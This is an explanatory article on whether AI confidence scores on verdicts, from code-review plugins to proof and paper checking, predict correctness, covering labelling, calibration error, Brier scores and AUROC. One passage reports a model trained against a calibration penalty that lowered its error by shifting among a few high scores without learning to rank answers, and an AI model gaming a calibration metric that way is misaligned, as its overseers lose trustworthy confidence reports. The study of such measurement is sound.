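# Whether an AI model's confidence in its verdict predicts that the verdict is right, under repeated review and adversarial checking

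## What a confidence score on an AI verdict is

AI models now review computer code, check mathematical proofs, referee papers and grade the answers of other models. Each of these jobs ends in a verdict, which is a judgement such as that a proof is valid or that a reported bug is real. Many systems attach a confidence score to the verdict, usually a number from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, and people use it to decide which verdicts to act on. This makes sense only if high-scoring verdicts are right more often than low-scoring ones. Whether they are has to be tested, and the answer can differ between systems and between kinds of material.

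### A code reviewer with a cut-off at 80

Anthropic's *Code Review*, a plugin for the company's programming assistant, Claude Code, has about 438,000 installs. It examines pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that await approval. Five instances of the model review each change in parallel. One checks it against CLAUDE.md, a file containing the project's rules for Claude, and another looks for bugs. A third reads the code's history, a fourth reads comments on earlier pull requests, and a fifth reads the comments in the code. Every problem they report gets a confidence score from 0 to 100. By default, the plugin posts only problems that score 80 or more, but users can change this cut-off.

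In the plugin's instructions, which OpenSkillIndex's *Awesome-omni-skill code-review* reproduces, a fresh instance of a smaller model scores each reported problem separately, rather than the instance that found it. The fresh instance receives the pull request, the description of the problem and the list of CLAUDE.md files, and returns a number. The instructions also tell the model not to build the program or check its types, so it scores the problem by reading the code without running it.

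A *finding* is a specific problem that a model reports in the material it reads, and every finding carries the verdict that the problem is real. A *reviewer* is a model instance that reads the material and gives a first verdict or a list of findings; the plugin has five. A *verifier* checks a verdict from another source. The plugin's scorer is a verifier, but an ordinary program can be one too, such as a test that triggers the alleged bug. Anthropic also runs a hosted review service with a verification step that compares candidate findings with "actual code behavior".

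A *refuter* is a verifier instructed only to show that the verdict is wrong. Claude comes close to this in Anthropic's *Claude Security*, a scanner for security holes, where it re-examines each result "to prove or disprove it", so refuting is half of its task.

### What an 80 could mean

The plugin's comments describe the problem and link to the code but leave out the score, so the programmer knows only that the finding scored at least 80. One natural reading is that the score is a probability, so about 80 of every 100 findings scored 80 would be real. It could also be only a ranking, in which case a finding scored 80 is more likely to be real than one scored 70, but the scores don't show how often either is right. Or the score could measure importance, so that a crash affecting every user scores higher than a misspelt label, however sure the scorer is of both.

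Boris Cherny, the plugin's author, tells users in *Code Review Plugin* that issues scored 80 or above are "usually correct". This leans towards reading the score as a probability, though "usually" could mean that 55 in 100 such issues are real, or that 95 are. The rubric given to the scorer is more detailed and mixes all three readings.

| Score | How sure the scorer is that the problem is real | What else the description includes |
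|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not at all; the finding fails light scrutiny | Also covers problems that were there before the change |
| 25 | It may be real, but the scorer could not verify it | Matters of style that CLAUDE.md does not mention |
| 50 | Verified as real | Perhaps a nitpick, or rare in practice |
| 75 | Double-checked and very likely real | Important and sure to come up in use, or named in CLAUDE.md |
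| 100 | Definitely real | Will happen frequently |

The scale measures something closer to whether a finding deserves a programmer's time than to the probability that it is real. A scorer that has verified a minor problem should be nearly certain that it is real, yet the rubric puts that problem at 50, below a more important one that is only "very likely" real. The scores therefore don't reliably rank findings by their chance of being real. A genuine bug even scores 0 if it was in the code before the change. It is reasonable to measure what deserves a programmer's time, but anyone who tests the scores against a list of real and unreal bugs is applying a different standard.

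The cut-off is 80, but none of the rubric's five descriptions is for that score. A scorer that uses only the rubric's values must give a finding 100 for it to be posted, so any cut-off from 76 to 99 would have the same effect.

Unlike this rubric, other designs rate confidence and severity separately. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, a guide to making a similar reviewer with the company's coding agent, uses a confidence score from 0 to 1 and a separate priority from 0 to 3 for each finding. Claude Security also rates severity and confidence separately. Separate ratings let readers distinguish a trivial bug the reviewer is sure of from a potentially disastrous one it is unsure of, when both might get a middling score on a combined scale.

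OpenAI's reviewer also gives a verdict on the whole change, "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect", with a separate confidence score. This score need not match the scores on the findings, because it is about a different claim. Suppose three findings each have a 60% chance of being real, these chances are independent, and any one of the bugs would make the patch incorrect. The chance that the patch is incorrect is then 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. A score therefore means little unless it is clear which claim it belongs to. For checking confidence against correctness, the score should mean only the chance that this particular verdict is right, and importance should be rated on a separate scale.

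### Where the number comes from

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the system picks one and adds it to the text. The model produces both a verdict, such as "patch is incorrect", and the confidence score that follows it in this way, often after writing out some reasoning.

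*ConfTuner* (2025), which presents a method for training models to give better scores, spells out the last step. The model has written its answer and then the word "Confidence:". Each whole number from 0 to 100 now has some probability of coming next, and whichever one the system picks becomes the score. If 80 has a probability of 40% and 85 a probability of 30%, one run may print 80 and the next run 85 for the same finding. The result is a *stated confidence*, a term that covers words such as "almost certain" as well as numbers. (Researchers often call it verbal confidence.)

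The 80 is thus generated text, not a rate calculated from past successes, but it need not be arbitrary. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked inside open models as they rated answers they had already given, mostly short answers to factual questions. The models had an internal signal of confidence immediately after the answer and used it later to produce the rating. When the researchers transplanted this signal from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the reported confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The signal also contained information beyond how probable the answer's words had been. So the number draws on some assessment of the answer. Whether that assessment is any good is a separate question, and rating another model's finding in a long code change is a rather different task from rating one's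 own answer to a trivia question.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can match correctness in two ways, and a system may have one without the other. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the share of verdicts that are right, so that 80% of the verdicts given 80% confidence are correct. *Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones, whatever the exact scores. Both terms are standard in medical prediction, where Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues warn in their 2019 paper *Calibration* that a model with good discrimination may still give risk estimates that are too high for all patients, whether or not they later fall ill.

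If it rains in a town on 30 days out of 100, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 30% of the days with that forecast. But wet and dry days get the same forecast, so it doesn't help people decide when to carry an umbrella.

A rival forecaster says 90% before every rainy day and 70% before every dry one. These forecasts rank the days perfectly, but they are much too high on average. They average 76% in a town where it rains on 30% of days, and it never rains on the days marked 70%. People who take the numbers at face value will carry an umbrella all year, but if they keep a record for a few months, they will learn to read 90% as rain and 70% as dry. A record of outcomes can correct bad calibration in this way as long as the ranking is good, but it can't fix the constant forecast, which doesn't distinguish one day from another.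 *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models for heart surgery, similarly notes that a model can discriminate perfectly between patients even when its probabilities are uniformly too high or too low.

In the code-review plugin, the constant forecaster would be a scorer that gives every finding a 30. No finding would reach the cut-off of 80, so the plugin would post nothing. With scores like the rival's, a cut-off of 80 would perfectly separate real findings from false ones, but a user who lowered it to 65 to catch a few more bugs would get every false finding too.

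Calibration and discrimination are properties of a set of verdicts. One false finding with a score of 80 doesn't show that the scores are badly calibrated, since one in five findings with that score should be false.

### One thousand findings

In an invented example that illustrates the remaining terms, a reviewer raises 1,000 findings in a large body of code, of which 300 are real. The *base rate*, the share of candidate findings that are true before anyone applies a check, is 30%. A programmer who acted on every finding would be right 30% of the time, so a score or a check is useful only if it improves on that.

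Suppose a filter accepts 250 of the 1,000 findings, and 200 of these are real. *Precision* is the share of accepted findings that are real, here 200 out of 250, or 80%. *Recall* is the share of real findings that the filter accepts, here 200 out of 300, or 67%. The programmer gets 50 false alarms and never sees 100 real bugs. Accepting everything would raise recall to 100% but lower precision to the base rate. Accepting only the surest finding might give 100% precision but a recall of one in 300. Anthropic's local review command lets users make this kind of choice. At the lowest effort setting, the review reports the findings it is most confident in, with fewer false positives, and higher settings broaden the coverage.

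Recall counts only the real findings that the reviewer raised. It excludes bugs that no reviewer noticed, and no filter can recover them. The share of correct decisions is a poor substitute for either of these measures, because a filter that rejected all 1,000 findings would be correct 700 times but would discard all 300 real ones.

Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. If the same filter is used on a cleaner body of code, where only 30 of 1,000 findings are real, it still accepts two-thirds of the real findings and one in 14 of the false ones. That is 20 real findings and about 69 false ones, so precision falls from 80% to about 22%. Van Calster and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine, where a model developed in a setting where a disease is common tends to overestimate the risk where it is rarer. Advice that findings above some score are usually correct could therefore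 be wrong for another project, even with the same filter.

To find out what a score is worth in a given system, someone has to work through these steps:

1. Label the verdicts, deciding for each of the 1,000 findings whether it was in fact real.
2. Measure how well the scores match those labels, with separate figures for calibration and discrimination.
3. Elicit the confidence, which means choosing how to obtain a score from a single reviewer.
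4. Repeat the review with the same model and count how often the same verdict comes back.
5. Compare the verdicts of different models, allowing for the mistakes they have in common.
6. Refute: have other instances attack each verdict, and work out how much surviving the attack should add to its credibility.
7. Check the surviving verdicts against the world, through experts, the people who maintain the code, and the running program.
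8. Set the threshold, using scores corrected in the light of the labels and weighing the cost of a false alarm against the cost of a missed bug.

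## Deciding which verdicts were right

To check whether verdicts given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, someone must first decide which of them were right. The decision on each verdict is its *label*, such as "real" or "not real", and the process of reaching it is *adjudication*. Every later measurement is calculated as if the labels were correct, so wrong labels can make the model's confidence seem more or less reliable than it is.

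Labels can come from an existing answer key, from running code, from errors that researchers plant, from experts, or from panels of AI models. Some sources cost far more than others, and they can't all be used to answer the same questions.

### Answer keys and running code

Using an existing answer key takes the least work, because someone else has already judged the claims. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (Deka and Singh, 2026) uses a key of 17,803 biomedical and health claims from five fact-checking datasets. Each claim is labelled "supported", "contradicted" or "unaddressed", where "unaddressed" means the available evidence doesn't settle it. Of the 1,752 claims in the test set, 406 are unaddressed. If the only labels were true and false, each of these claims would have to get one of them, and a model that correctly declined to decide would lose marks.

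These labels also depend on particular reference evidence, which the model may not have. Deka and Singh had a system search PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for each claim. For claims with a known source paper, that paper was among the top ten results only 22% of the time. A model that read the other results and answered "unaddressed" could be marked wrong even if its answer was correct for the papers it read.

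Running code gives more reliable labels. If a test triggers an alleged bug, the bug exists, regardless of how confident the reviewer was. A test that fails to trigger it is weaker evidence, because the test may have used the wrong input.

Execution also settles only the claim that someone has turned into code. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) used execution to label AI reviewers' complaints about numbers in scientific papers. A language model turned each complaint into a calculation, a second run confirmed that the numbers were in the paper, and a program did the arithmetic. The arithmetic is reliable, but a model still chose which calculation to run. For complaints about mathematics, the team used computer algebra, which can confirm that a derivation follows from its starting equation but can't detect an error in that equation. The team therefore added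 a step in which a language model compares the equation with the standard form, so these labels also rest partly on a model's judgement.

### Errors planted in real papers

Nobody knows how many errors a real paper contains, so nobody can say what share of them a reviewer found. Researchers therefore plant errors in papers and count how many the reviewer reports. This method also counts errors that every reviewer misses, which are left out when researchers only label the reviewers' findings.

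In their audit, Zubeldia and colleagues used 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints (papers posted before peer review). All appeared after the tested models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the correct text. A model planted up to 12 errors in each paper, covering citations, numbers, mathematics and general issues, in subtle, clear and blatant versions. The researchers spread each paper's errors over three copies, with at most four per copy, and left a fourth copy without planted errors. One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so the total was 357.

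In one abstract, an edit changed 14 dwarf galaxies to 140, although the number was still 14 in the rest of the paper. Another paper reported a 200-fold speed-up on a 13-hour calculation, and the edit changed the new running time from 4 minutes to 6. One of the subtle general errors was "affect" in place of "effect".

Twelve reviewing systems then read the copies. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, found the most planted errors in astrophysics, at 71%. GPT-5.5 with a long prompt found the most in machine learning, at 81%. Two small models that other teams had trained for reviewing found less than 3% in either field.

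These rates depend on which errors the researchers planted, and natural errors may be harder or easier to find. The severity grades are also an unreliable guide to how hard an error is to find. In the machine-learning papers, the more capable systems found 71% of the subtle general errors, mostly typos and the like, but only 45% of the clear ones, such as a methods section that contradicts the results.

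A planted error may also be one that no reader could catch, in which case missing it isn't the reviewer's fault. The audit's automatic check confirmed that each edit changed the text and that the paper still compiled, but it didn't test whether the error was detectable. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), by contrast, each of the 145 errors planted in 55 conference submissions had to leave evidence in the paper that contradicted it. For example, if an edit changed a speed-up in the abstract from 2.25 to 2.5, the results still gave 2.25.

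Both lists contain only the planted errors, so they can't be used to judge anything else that a reviewer reports. In Alharbi's study, half of the reviews written from text alone described figures that the model had never received, and the list can't be used to mark these descriptions as false. Planted errors therefore measure recall but not precision, and most confidence scores belong to findings that are on no list.

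### Where model judges agree

Zubeldia and colleagues used the clean copies, in which nobody had planted an error, to label such unlisted findings. A published preprint can have real flaws, so a reviewer who criticises a clean copy may well be right, and someone has to judge each criticism.

The researchers gave the full paper to a panel of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which judged whether each general criticism was valid. Another panel from the same companies matched reviews to the list of planted errors. The table shows how well the judges on each panel agreed, measured by *r*, the correlation between two judges' yes-or-no votes. It is 1 if they always vote alike and 0 if their votes are unrelated.

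| Question for the panel | r in astrophysics | r in machine learning | Check by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this review report this planted error? | 0.90–0.91 | 0.90–0.93 | 132 decisions on one paper, 96% agreement |
| Is this unlisted general criticism valid? | 0.32–0.58 | 0.37–0.53 | None |

Matching is much like marking an exam with an answer key, so the high agreement is unsurprising. The panel may still be slightly generous. In all five cases where it disagreed with the person who checked it, the panel credited a review with finding an error that the person thought the review had missed.

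The judges may have agreed on most unlisted criticisms despite the low r. The panel judged only 3% of the stronger systems' general criticisms false, and r can be low when rejections are rare even if judges usually agree. Suppose two judges each reject 5% of criticisms, and r is 0.4. They will cast the same vote on 94% of criticisms, but when one judge rejects a criticism, the other will reject it only 43% of the time. This disagreement over rejections matters because a confidence score is useful mainly for picking out the findings that deserve rejection.

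Random mistakes in the labels make good scores look worse. If 10% of labels are wrong, then among verdicts with a true 95% chance of being right, the labels will show only 86% as correct (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). A perfectly calibrated score of 95 will therefore seem nine points too high. Similarly, verdicts that are right 5% of the time will seem to be right 14% of the time. The scores will also seem to rank verdicts less well than they do. Improving the scorer cannot remove this effect, so a calibration figure needs an estimate of label error beside it.

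Mistakes that the judge and the reviewer share do the opposite, because the judge approves the reviewer's error and a confident mistake counts as a success. Zubeldia and colleagues tested for one form of this, in which judges favour reviewers built on models from their own company, and found no sign of it. Compared with the other two judges, a judge from the reviewer's own company credited 1.4 percentage points fewer detections in astrophysics and 0.2 fewer in machine learning. But the test covered only the matching panel, and it couldn't detect a preference that all three judges share.

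The method of labelling can also affect comparisons between kinds of finding. In the audit, 30% of mathematical criticisms in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were judged false, compared with the 3% for general ones. The computer-algebra tool checked the mathematical criticisms and the panel checked the general ones, so some of this gap may come from the difference in method. The tool is also part of Skepthical, one of the systems being tested.

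### When experts disagree

Human experts can disagree just as much when there is no answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 model-written research proposals from 1 to 5 and state their confidence. Four researchers read each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The team checked how often each researcher's preferences between proposals matched those of the two researchers in the other pair.

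Before the discussion, the researchers' preferences matched 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time. Agreement across all confidence levels was 49% after the discussion, so discussion alone doesn't explain the higher figure. Among these experts, strong confidence went with more agreement only after they had talked.

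The resulting benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels at its highest effort setting and 48% at a low setting, and the other models did no better than chance. With only 92 pairs, guessing can easily score anywhere from 40% to 60%, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

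The 77% agreement rate also limits what any judge could score. Suppose every pair has a better proposal, and each expert independently picks it with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 77% when q is about 87%. About 13% of the labels would then be wrong, and a judge that always picked the better proposal would score only about 87%. If that judge gave every verdict 100% confidence, it would appear overconfident by about 13 points. If experts tend to make the same mistakes, more than 13% of the labels are wrong, because some of the agreement comes from shared errors.

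More careful reading would remove only some of the disagreement. From recordings of the discussions, the team attributed 17% of it to one researcher misreading the proposal, 9% to not knowing earlier work and 6% to confusing text. Extra time might well help with these, since a commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. But extra time is unlikely to settle the 23% that came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently.

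One alternative is to wait and see how the research turns out. The benchmark *TastyBench* uses how quickly a paper gathers citations as its label for good research. This needs no panel of experts, but citations measure attention as well as quality, and the benchmark's creators suspect that the measure is flawed.

### Three questions behind one label

A judge who calls a finding "valid" may mean that the problem exists, that it matters, or that the finding answers the question the reviewer was asked. The planted "affect", for example, is a real error but hardly matters. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute their panel's low agreement to this kind of ambiguity. Without an answer key, it is unclear whether a criticism is "a real but minor issue or a spurious one".

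A test of confidence can mislead if the labels measure something other than what the score predicts. Suppose a reviewer gives each of 100 findings a score of 90, meaning a 90% chance that the problem exists. Of these problems, 90 exist, but only 60 are worth fixing. The score is perfectly calibrated against labels for whether the problem exists, but 30 points too high against labels for whether it is worth fixing.

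Models can also answer a different question from the one they were asked. Baig and colleagues told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the prompt it was written for. When both proposals came from the same prompt, the models' explanations still suggested that the prompt had driven their choice in 42% of cases. Hiding the prompt raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 points, but there were only 18 of them. Some of the models' wrong verdicts may have been reasonable judgments of which proposal better answered the prompt.

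It is therefore better to label existence, importance and relevance separately, and to compare the confidence score only with the label for the claim it is about. Each label also needs an option for cases the labeller can't decide. The audit had one, "ambiguous", and counted only clearly false criticisms as false positives, so its false-positive rate of 2.8% for Skepthical in astrophysics doesn't mean the other 97.2% of criticisms were valid.

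### Findings that nobody labels

In ordinary use, only accepted findings get labels. Programmers who use the code-review plugin, for example, never see the findings below its cut-off, so they can't label them. Their labels can show how often posted findings are right, but not how many real bugs the cut-off discards.

In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 findings are real. A loose cut-off keeps 700 findings, 255 of them real, and drops 300, 45 of them real. Someone who labels only the kept findings will learn that precision is 36%, but recall could be anything from 46%, if every dropped finding is real, to 100%, if none is. They also can't check whether low-scoring findings are real as often as their scores imply.

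Labelling all 300 dropped findings would settle this, but labelling a random sample takes less work. A random 60 should include about 9 real findings, or 15%, which scales to 45 among all 300 dropped. Added to the 255 real findings that were kept, that makes 300 real findings in total and a recall of 85%. The estimate is rough, because 9 in 60 is consistent with about 25 to 80 real findings among those dropped. Recall would then be between about 76% and 91%, a much narrower range than before. If the dropped findings had an average score of 5 out of 100, the sample would also suggest that low scores are too low.

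The sample of dropped findings has to be random, because a labeller who picks the most promising ones will overestimate the share that are real. Each sampled finding also has to count five times when the two groups are combined, because it stands for five dropped findings. Otherwise the estimated base rate would be 35% (264 of 760 findings) instead of the true 30%.

Filtering by the labellers' own confidence causes a similar problem. *TASTE* keeps only pairs on which an expert was sure and saw a large difference. This makes the labels more reliable, but a model that does well on these pairs may do worse on the close calls that the filter removed.

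### Blinding, second opinions and old labels

Someone who sees a score of 95 beside a finding may look harder for reasons to accept it. The labels will then follow the scores, and the scores will seem to predict correctness. Labellers should therefore not see the score, which system produced the finding, or whether it passed the cut-off. The person who checked the audit's matching panel did not know the panel's decisions or which system had written each review. The order of presentation also affects model judges. Models in *TASTE* changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places, so Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders.

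A second, independent label on at least a random subset of verdicts shows how noisy the labels are, which is impossible to tell with a single labeller. Only one person checked the audit's panel, so either side could have been wrong in the five disagreements. Alharbi used a model to judge whether reviews had found the planted errors, and an author who rechecked 63 of its decisions agreed with 58. If two labellers still disagree after discussing a case, the analyst can calculate the results twice, counting the verdict first as right and then as wrong. The gap between the two shows how much the results depend on unresolved cases.

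A label also applies to only one version of the material. Alharbi found that the conference's public copy of an accepted paper is the final version, not the one the human reviewers read. A criticism that was correct at the time can look false in the final copy because the authors have fixed the problem. The same happens with code, so a finding about Monday's version should be checked against that version.

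Labels can also go out of date when standards change. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found that stricter checking lowered a model's measured accuracy on one task from 95.6% to 82.1%, and a review across the paper's tasks confirmed that 67 of the old labels were outdated. A sudden drop in accuracy after a verifier becomes stricter is a reason to recheck the labels as well as the verifier. But rechecking just the labels that the verifier disagrees with can only raise its measured accuracy, because labels that match its mistakes stay in place. A random sample of the remaining labels needs rechecking too.

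## Measuring whether confidence matches correctness

Once each verdict has been labeled right or wrong, checking whether confidence matches correctness requires only those labels and the model's confidence score for each verdict. Few developers publish the result. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) read the technical reports of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All the reports included scores on dozens of benchmarks, but none included a calibration figure.

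Several measures are in common use, and they can give opposite impressions of the same system. The invented example of 1,000 findings, of which 300 are real, shows how. Suppose the scorer gives only four different scores:

| Stated confidence | Findings | Real | Share real | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 400 | 180 | 45% | 50 |
| 85 | 300 | 75 | 25% | 60 |
| 70 | 200 | 35 | 17.5% | 52.5 |
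| 50 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 40 |
| All (mean 82.5) | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 52.5 |

Every finding carries the verdict that the problem is real, so a verdict is right if the problem is real. Models tend to bunch their confidence scores on a few values, as with the four scores here. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its answers.

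### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots a model's confidence against how often its verdicts are right. The analyst groups the verdicts by confidence score, then calculates the mean confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each group. Each group becomes one point, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. Perfectly calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

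The four points in the example lie far below the diagonal, so the scores are much too high. But the points rise from 10% real at a score of 50 to 45% real at 95, so the scores contain some information about which findings are real. If they contained none, the points would form a flat line at about 30%.

A point based on five verdicts looks the same on the diagram as one based on 400, so the number of verdicts should appear next to each point.

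### Expected calibration error

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance between the points and the diagonal. Each group counts in proportion to its size:

ECE = sum over groups of (group size ÷ total) × |share right − mean confidence|

For the 1,000 findings, this is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.525 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.525, so the scores are 52.5 points away from the truth on average.

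The vertical bars in the formula remove the sign, so ECE is the same whether a scorer's confidence is 20 points too high or 20 points too low. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports the signed gap, which is mean confidence minus the share right. In the example the signed gap is 82.5% − 30%, or 52.5 points. It equals the ECE because every group is overconfident. If some groups were overconfident and others underconfident, their signed gaps would partly cancel, and the ECE would be larger than the overall signed gap.

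A much bigger problem is that ECE does not measure discrimination. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) gives a one-line proof. If a model always states its overall accuracy as its confidence, such as 30% when it is right 30% of the time, all its verdicts fall into one group where the mean confidence equals the share right, so its ECE is zero.

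Training can lower a model's ECE without improving its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports this result for Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics problems. The model earned a reward for right answers and lost some of it when its stated confidence was far from the outcome. Nearly all its confidence scores started at a few high values. During training, it moved among those values until the average was about right, but it rarely tried a low score on an answer that deserved one.

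### An error of 2% on proofs that nearly all failed

*TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) shows that a low calibration error can be misleading when a task is very hard. Models tried to prove 398 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science, stating their confidence while writing each proof. Three runs of GPT-5.5 then judged each proof, which counted as accepted if at least two runs passed it.

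The comparison used root-mean-square calibration error, a close relative of ECE. It squares each group's gap, averages the squares weighted by group size, and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. For the 1,000 findings, it comes to 0.528. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest errors in the comparison, between 1.7% and 2.5% depending on its effort setting. GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting had an error of 10.8%, and GPT-5.5 reached 19.1%.

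Opus 4.8 had a calibration error of roughly 2%, but only 1.8% to 2.3% of its proofs were accepted, which is seven to nine out of 398 at each setting. GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting had 18.1% accepted. A model with Opus 4.8's acceptance rate could get about the same calibration error by giving every proof 0% confidence, because all its proofs would fall in one group and the error would equal the acceptance rate. Yang and colleagues likewise note that the low errors are consistent with confidence that stays near the low acceptance rate, and don't show that the model can pick out its rare accepted proofs. The model with the lowest calibration error also proved the fewest theorems.

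The panel's acceptance labels may also undercount correct proofs. One of the researchers read ten accepted proofs by GPT-5.5 and found all ten correct, but we can't infer much from this about how many correct proofs the panel rejected. If the panel wrongly rejected even 2% of Opus 4.8's proofs, the model's true success rate would be about twice the measured rate.

### The Brier score

The *Brier score* does take discrimination into account. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

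Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A finding with a confidence of 95 adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 if it is real and 0.95² = 0.9025 if it is not, so confident mistakes dominate the total. The average over the 1,000 findings is 0.472.

The difference between confidence and outcome is squared so that a scorer does best by stating the true chance that a verdict is right. If that chance is p and the scorer states q, the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*. The absolute difference isn't proper, because it rewards exaggeration. If a verdict has a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty under that rule is 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%.

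A Brier score of 0.472 means little until it is split into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

| Part | How to calculate it | For the 1,000 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Average over groups of (mean confidence − share right)² | 0.279 |
| Resolution | Average over groups of (share right in the group − share right overall)² | 0.017 |
| Uncertainty | Share right overall × share wrong overall | 0.210 |

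As with ECE, each group counts in proportion to its size. Reliability, despite its name, measures miscalibration, so a low value is good. Resolution measures how much the share of correct verdicts differs between groups, so a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and would be the same for any scorer. The three parts add up exactly if every verdict in a group has the same score, and approximately otherwise.

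Uncertainty is also the Brier score of the constant forecaster, which always predicts 30%, because its reliability penalty and resolution are both zero. That score is 0.21. The scorer in the example does much worse, at 0.472, so a user who took its numbers literally would be better off ignoring them and assuming that each finding has a 30% chance of being real.

The poor Brier score comes almost entirely from the reliability term, though, which can be corrected using labels. If a confidence of 95 were read as 45%, 85 as 25% and so on, the Brier score would fall to 0.21 − 0.017 = 0.193, slightly better than the constant forecast. Resolution would equal the uncertainty, 0.21, if the confidence scores separated right verdicts from wrong ones perfectly. Here it is 0.017, or 8% of that maximum.

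Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, used the same split on real data. They compared three kinds of confidence on 842 questions, 28% of which small open models had answered correctly. The first was the confidence the model stated in words, which the team converted to probabilities. The second was the output of a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The third was how often the model gave the same answer in ten runs.

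| Kind of confidence | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in words | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement over ten runs | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence ranks first on ECE and agreement ranks last, but the Brier score reverses this order. Agreement had nearly five times the miscalibration of stated confidence and only twice the resolution. The difference in resolution still affected the Brier score more, because it was much larger in absolute terms than the difference in miscalibration. Stated confidence had a low ECE because its calibrated values were close to the base rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, they never went above 50%.

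Brier scores can't be fairly compared between systems whose accuracy differs, because the uncertainty part of the score differs too. In *Confidence Bench*, a set of 200 multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and a human volunteer had almost the same Brier score, 0.103 and 0.105, but the model answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and the volunteer 70.5%. If each had always given their overall accuracy as their confidence, the model would have scored about 0.143 and the volunteer about 0.208. Compared with those baselines, the volunteer's actual confidence lowered the score by about half and the model's by a little over a quarter, so the volunteer's confidence was much more useful.

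ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare every model with a baseline of 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and stating 25% each time. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. It is a natural baseline for a quiz, but the constant forecast at a system's own accuracy is the more informative one for judging its confidence. The same applies to rare successes. In the theorem-proving benchmark, always stating 2% would give an impressive-looking Brier score of about 0.02.

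### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", a curve from signal detection, but the calculation doesn't need the curve.)

Pairing each of 300 real findings with each of 700 false ones gives 210,000 pairs. The real finding has the higher score in 108,675 pairs, the false one in 38,175, and the two are tied in 63,150. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) gives the usual rule of counting each tie as half a win. AUROC is then (108,675 + 31,575) ÷ 210,000, or 0.67.

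Ties make up 30% of the pairs. Counting them as losses would give 0.52, and counting them as wins would give 0.82. Custom code that compares scores with "greater than" or "at least" will unintentionally produce one of these values.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the scorer had written 45, 25, 17.5 and 10 instead of 95, 85, 70 and 50, the AUROC would still be 0.67. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore consider AUROC less useful than calibration for a system in use, since users see the numbers rather than the ranking. That objection is fair when nobody will correct the numbers, but the ranking matters more if someone has labels and can correct them, as it did for the two rain forecasters.

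AUROC also weights all parts of the ranking equally, while most users care about the top. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested models that judged whether students' answers met a marking criterion. On one set of short science answers, the average AUROC across four large models was 0.66 for the probability of the model's "yes" or "no" token and 0.64 for its stated confidence. But a teacher willing to accept 10% errors could have automated 31% of the marking with stated confidence and 20% with token probability.

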